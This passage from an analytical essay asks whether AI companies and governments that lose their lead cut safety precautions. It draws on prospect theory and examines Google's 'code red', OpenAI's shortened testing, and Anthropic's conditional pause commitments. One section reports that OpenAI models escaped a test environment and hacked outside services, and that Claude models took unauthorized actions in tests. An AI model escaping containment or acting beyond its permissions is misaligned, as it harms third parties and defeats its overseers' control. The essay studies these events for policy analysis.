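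Gaba and Greve acknowledge evidence that airlines' safety records get worse when margins are low, and they don't conclude that struggling airlines are safer to fly with. Senior managers decide whether to sell aircraft, and they know the public is watching after a crash. Savings on training or maintenance are made lower in the company and attract less attention. Gaba and Greve suggest that managers may replace aircraft partly to make up for the danger those savings create. An AI company in difficulty might likewise withdraw a model after a public failure while continuing to cut routine testing, so counting its visible safety decisions could give the wrong impression of how careful it is overall.

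These studies measure financial trouble, which an AI laggard with generous investors may not have. None of them compares an airline that lost first place with one that never had it. Airlines also work under detailed safety regulation. An accident destroys an airline's own property and kills its customers, whereas many of the people an AI company endangers are not its customers.

### Leaders who want their position back

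In international relations, the case for prospect theory rests on examples of leaders who took great risks to reverse a loss. The political scientist Rose McDermott applied the theory to President Jimmy Carter's 1980 decision to send a military mission to rescue American hostages in Iran. Carter had lost standing at home and abroad, and negotiations had not freed the hostages. A rescue could restore his position at once, but attempting one was far more dangerous than continuing to negotiate. The mission failed and eight American servicemen died.

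Jack Levy, another political scientist, used prospect theory to explain why both sides of a dispute might take risks. A state that gains territory soon comes to regard it as its own, while the state that lost it still compares its position with what it held before, so both believe they are defending what belongs to them. A new leader in AI could likewise come to see its lead as its own and take risks to keep it.

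Levy and McDermott also acknowledged that the theory is hard to apply. Historians can rarely observe the reference point a leader used, and they can easily choose one afterwards that fits the decision. If Carter was comparing his situation with the one before the hostages were taken, he faced a loss and gambled on a rescue to undo it. But he may have concluded that negotiation had failed and that a rescue was the best remaining option, in which case the theory adds little to the explanation.

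The same freedom to choose a reference point would make the argument about AI laggards almost impossible to refute. If a government that is behind drops a safety requirement, an analyst can say that it still measures itself against its former lead, or that it has accepted second place if it keeps the requirement.

Generalizing from a president to a government is also difficult. *No Substitute for Experience* (2017) noted that researchers still knew little about how individuals' traits and biases combine in foreign policy. Kertzer and Wayne's comments suggest that advisers won't necessarily cancel out a leader's appetite for risk, but an experiment with groups can't recreate a state in which a finance ministry, an army and a legislature want different things and may disagree about what the country has lost.

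A researcher can make the theory easier to refute by first identifying the government's reference point from speeches, budgets and planning papers that predate the decision, and only then checking what the government did about safety. These records should show whether officials thought they had lost a lead and whether they thought dropping a safety precaution would win it back.

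## What AI developers and governments have done when behind or ahead

AI companies' planning documents rarely become public, but the press obtained some of Google's after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They describe a company in the position where the break-even effect should appear, because a much smaller company had publicly overtaken Google with technology that Google had helped pioneer.

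### Google after ChatGPT, and xAI

Google's executives declared a "code red" in December 2022 because they saw ChatGPT as a threat to the company's search business, according to CSET's *Worth Knowing*, a Georgetown University newsletter. Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI, according to a company presentation described in *Google Calls in Help From Larry Page and Sergey Brin* (Grant, 2023). Through a fast track called the Green Lane, it pushed the employees who check whether products are fair and ethical to approve them sooner. It also wanted the teams building AI to do their own reviews.

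A rival's success prompted these plans, and they concern precautions as well as effort, so they are fairly good evidence that a company that falls behind will accept more risk. But a presentation doesn't show how many reviews Google actually shortened, or what longer reviews would have caught. The reviews also dealt with fairness and ethics, which overlap only partly with safety.

Whether Google was trying to win something back is much less clear. Its search business was still intact, so its managers were mostly trying to prevent a loss. A manager with no feelings about the lost lead could also have reasoned that each month of delay would let OpenAI sign up more users. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), which interviewed six current and former Google and Meta employees, found similar pressure at Meta, where staff wrote memos urging faster approval of AI products. Meta had no lead in chatbots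 to recover, so the memos suggest that competition alone can produce the pressure, although they came from employees and were not management decisions.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had no old lead to restore either. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the kind of safety report that its main American rivals usually publish with a major model. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called this reckless. xAI published a model card, a document describing the model and its safety tests, the following month.

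xAI may have run the tests without publishing a report, in which case withholding the results would have saved it little time. It may instead have skipped work in order to catch up, or its managers may have cared less about such reports than its competitors did, for reasons unrelated to the company's rank.

### OpenAI's shorter tests

OpenAI had the most widely used chatbot in April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that the company was giving testers days for work that had previously taken months. The Decoder also mentions reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, released in 2023. OpenAI had come to rely more on automated tests, so it cut its checking by less than the shorter schedule suggests, but automated tests are less useful for finding dangers that nobody has thought to test for.

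The race models explain safety cuts by the leading company better than a lost lead does. In those models, a leader with only a small lead in capability has reason to give up safety to stay ahead. Google and the Chinese developer DeepSeek were both close enough by then to make that plausible.

In the same month, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities. It added that it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

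A reasonable argument for the clause is that withholding a dangerous system prevents less harm once a similar one is available. But OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the conditions, and other companies could adopt the same rule and then cite each other's releases as justification. The break-even effect doesn't explain the clause well, because the clause applies to leaders and laggards alike and depends on what a rival releases, whether or not OpenAI has lost anything.

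By contrast, OpenAI had earlier committed in its Charter to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.) A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. A company that kept this promise would have close to zero enmity towards a careful rival and little reason to cut corners. But the promise is a weak constraint because OpenAI would judge which rivals qualified.

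OpenAI declared a "code red" in December 2025, after Google released its Gemini 3 model. According to press accounts, chief executive Sam Altman told staff in a memo to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and put off work on advertising and on shopping and health agents. Because the delayed projects were commercial, the memo is evidence that OpenAI redirected its effort, but not that it reduced safety work. A company trying to regain its lead can free up resources by delaying other products, without cutting testing.

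### Anthropic's promise to delay

Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI at the front of the field, used to have a safety commitment that did not depend on its rivals. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's first Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

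Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026. In Appendix A of version 3.4, its promises to delay "highly capable" models now depend on its competitors. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research appears to have doubled the pace of progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
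|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can argue strongly that they have contained the risk | To match or exceed their overall protection, and to delay until it can |
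| A competitor has a significantly better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match its standard, without necessarily delaying |
| A competitor with weak protections is level or ahead | No specific promise to delay |

The appendix leaves out the situation in the last row, which matters most for the argument about laggards. Anthropic has said that it will promise less caution when it is behind a careless rival than when it is clearly ahead.

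Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on every developer. If one company stops to improve its safeguards while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections determine how fast the field moves, and the careful company can no longer do safety research or influence the field. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for. In June 2026, it made a similar argument, reported by Quartz (2026), that a pause by one lab would change who leads without producing the wider deliberation Anthropic wanted.

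Anthropic also states that Appendix A does not stop it from pausing in other circumstances, and that it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. So the last row leaves Anthropic to decide whether to race or pause at the time when competitive pressure will be greatest.

Critics object to dropping the old promise. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks, blames companies' earlier inaction. In comments quoted in Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, he says the race might not have escalated if companies had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

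Tegmark's reply doesn't show that a lone pause would work now, since a race can be real whoever started it. The more important disagreement is about what Anthropic achieves by staying near the front. If its presence makes other developers much safer, giving up that position would lose that benefit. The case for conditional promises is much weaker if Anthropic mostly makes them hurry.

In either case, strategy explains the policy better than bias does. Anthropic's promise to use a lead for safety, and to stop doing so once the lead is gone, closely resembles the leader's choice in *Racing to the Precipice*, and a developer could adopt such a rule without any loss aversion.

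### Two leaders slow down

Events in the summer of 2026 put some of these policies under pressure. In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked other services as well as Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might meet its "Critical" threshold for cyberattack capability.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. This stage of training rewards a model for successful behavior. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August. The company estimated that new monitoring would add roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it monitored. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that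 OpenAI had never before paused development over safety.

OpenAI slowed down even though, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic had said only days earlier that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. This seems to count against the prediction that a leader with close rivals will cut precautions.

OpenAI had its own reasons to pause, though. It had committed in its framework to pausing development at the Critical threshold, and it had just suffered a very public failure. Altman said the shift towards safety would have a cost but would be worth it to maintain confidence in US companies, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). The low-profit airlines that sold aircraft after a crash seem to have made a similar calculation. The pause was also short, and OpenAI kept working on products.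 It released GPT-6 Astra in early September, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

Despite the announced pause, OpenAI may have loosened its precautions that same summer. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Anthropic soon slowed down as well. It paused some training after its Claude models took unauthorized actions during tests, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). At the end of November, it also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). Michael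 Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* (2026) adds that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and will delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

With OpenAI so close, Anthropic probably did not have the clear lead that would oblige it to delay under Appendix A, so these steps suggest that it at least partly meant what it said about pausing in other cases. The cost is hard to judge. Its chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company has often given up revenue or parts of its commercial lead for its mission. But Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, so investors do not seem to have seen six weeks as a disaster.

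Amodei thinks Anthropic can do more to move other companies towards safer practices when it leads, though he accepts that its example still has some effect when it is behind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, responds that if a company can set an example from second place, it has less reason to race for first.

Lifland (2026) sees time as the bigger problem in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project think that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, and the US lead over China is much shorter than that. A six-week delay is tiny by comparison, so a company could accept one without showing whether it would give up its position.

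Still, both companies slowed alone, which many of their own employees considered very difficult. More than 1,200 people at leading AI companies signed a petition for an international means of slowing development, saying that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any lab from slowing alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. A lab evidently can slow alone for a few weeks, but neither company has shown that it would do so for a year while a rival caught up.

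### Beijing and Washington

China is behind the United States in AI, but its government has been quicker to regulate. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require security assessments for services that could sway public opinion. In January 2025, President Donald Trump revoked President Joe Biden's order requiring developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government.

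So the laggard added rules while the leader dropped some, the reverse of what the simple argument predicts. But this contrast deserves little weight, because the Chinese measures deal heavily with political content, which has little to do with safety risk, and the two governments disagree about regulation for many reasons besides their positions in AI. China's government may want closer control of AI companies whether or not it is ahead.

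According to Axios, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could not pause because China would not, and that if China pulled ahead, "nothing else matters". Taken literally, his statement is close to maximum enmity, which makes a closely followed leader most reckless in the race models.

Fear of losing the lead may also contribute, but it is a different motive from wanting to recover a lost position. Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the petition, warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks, according to Axios. Governments that are still ahead can have this fear too.

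### What safety grades can tell us

Comparisons across many companies should be more informative than individual cases. In its December 2025 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies, including xAI, Meta and DeepSeek, grades in the D range. These grades fit the claim that laggards are less careful.

However, the index relies heavily on what companies disclose, which favors those with the staff and inclination to publish safety documents. A company with a low grade may also have been careless from the start, rather than because it fell behind. The index does not compare former leaders with laggards that never led, so it cannot test for the break-even effect.
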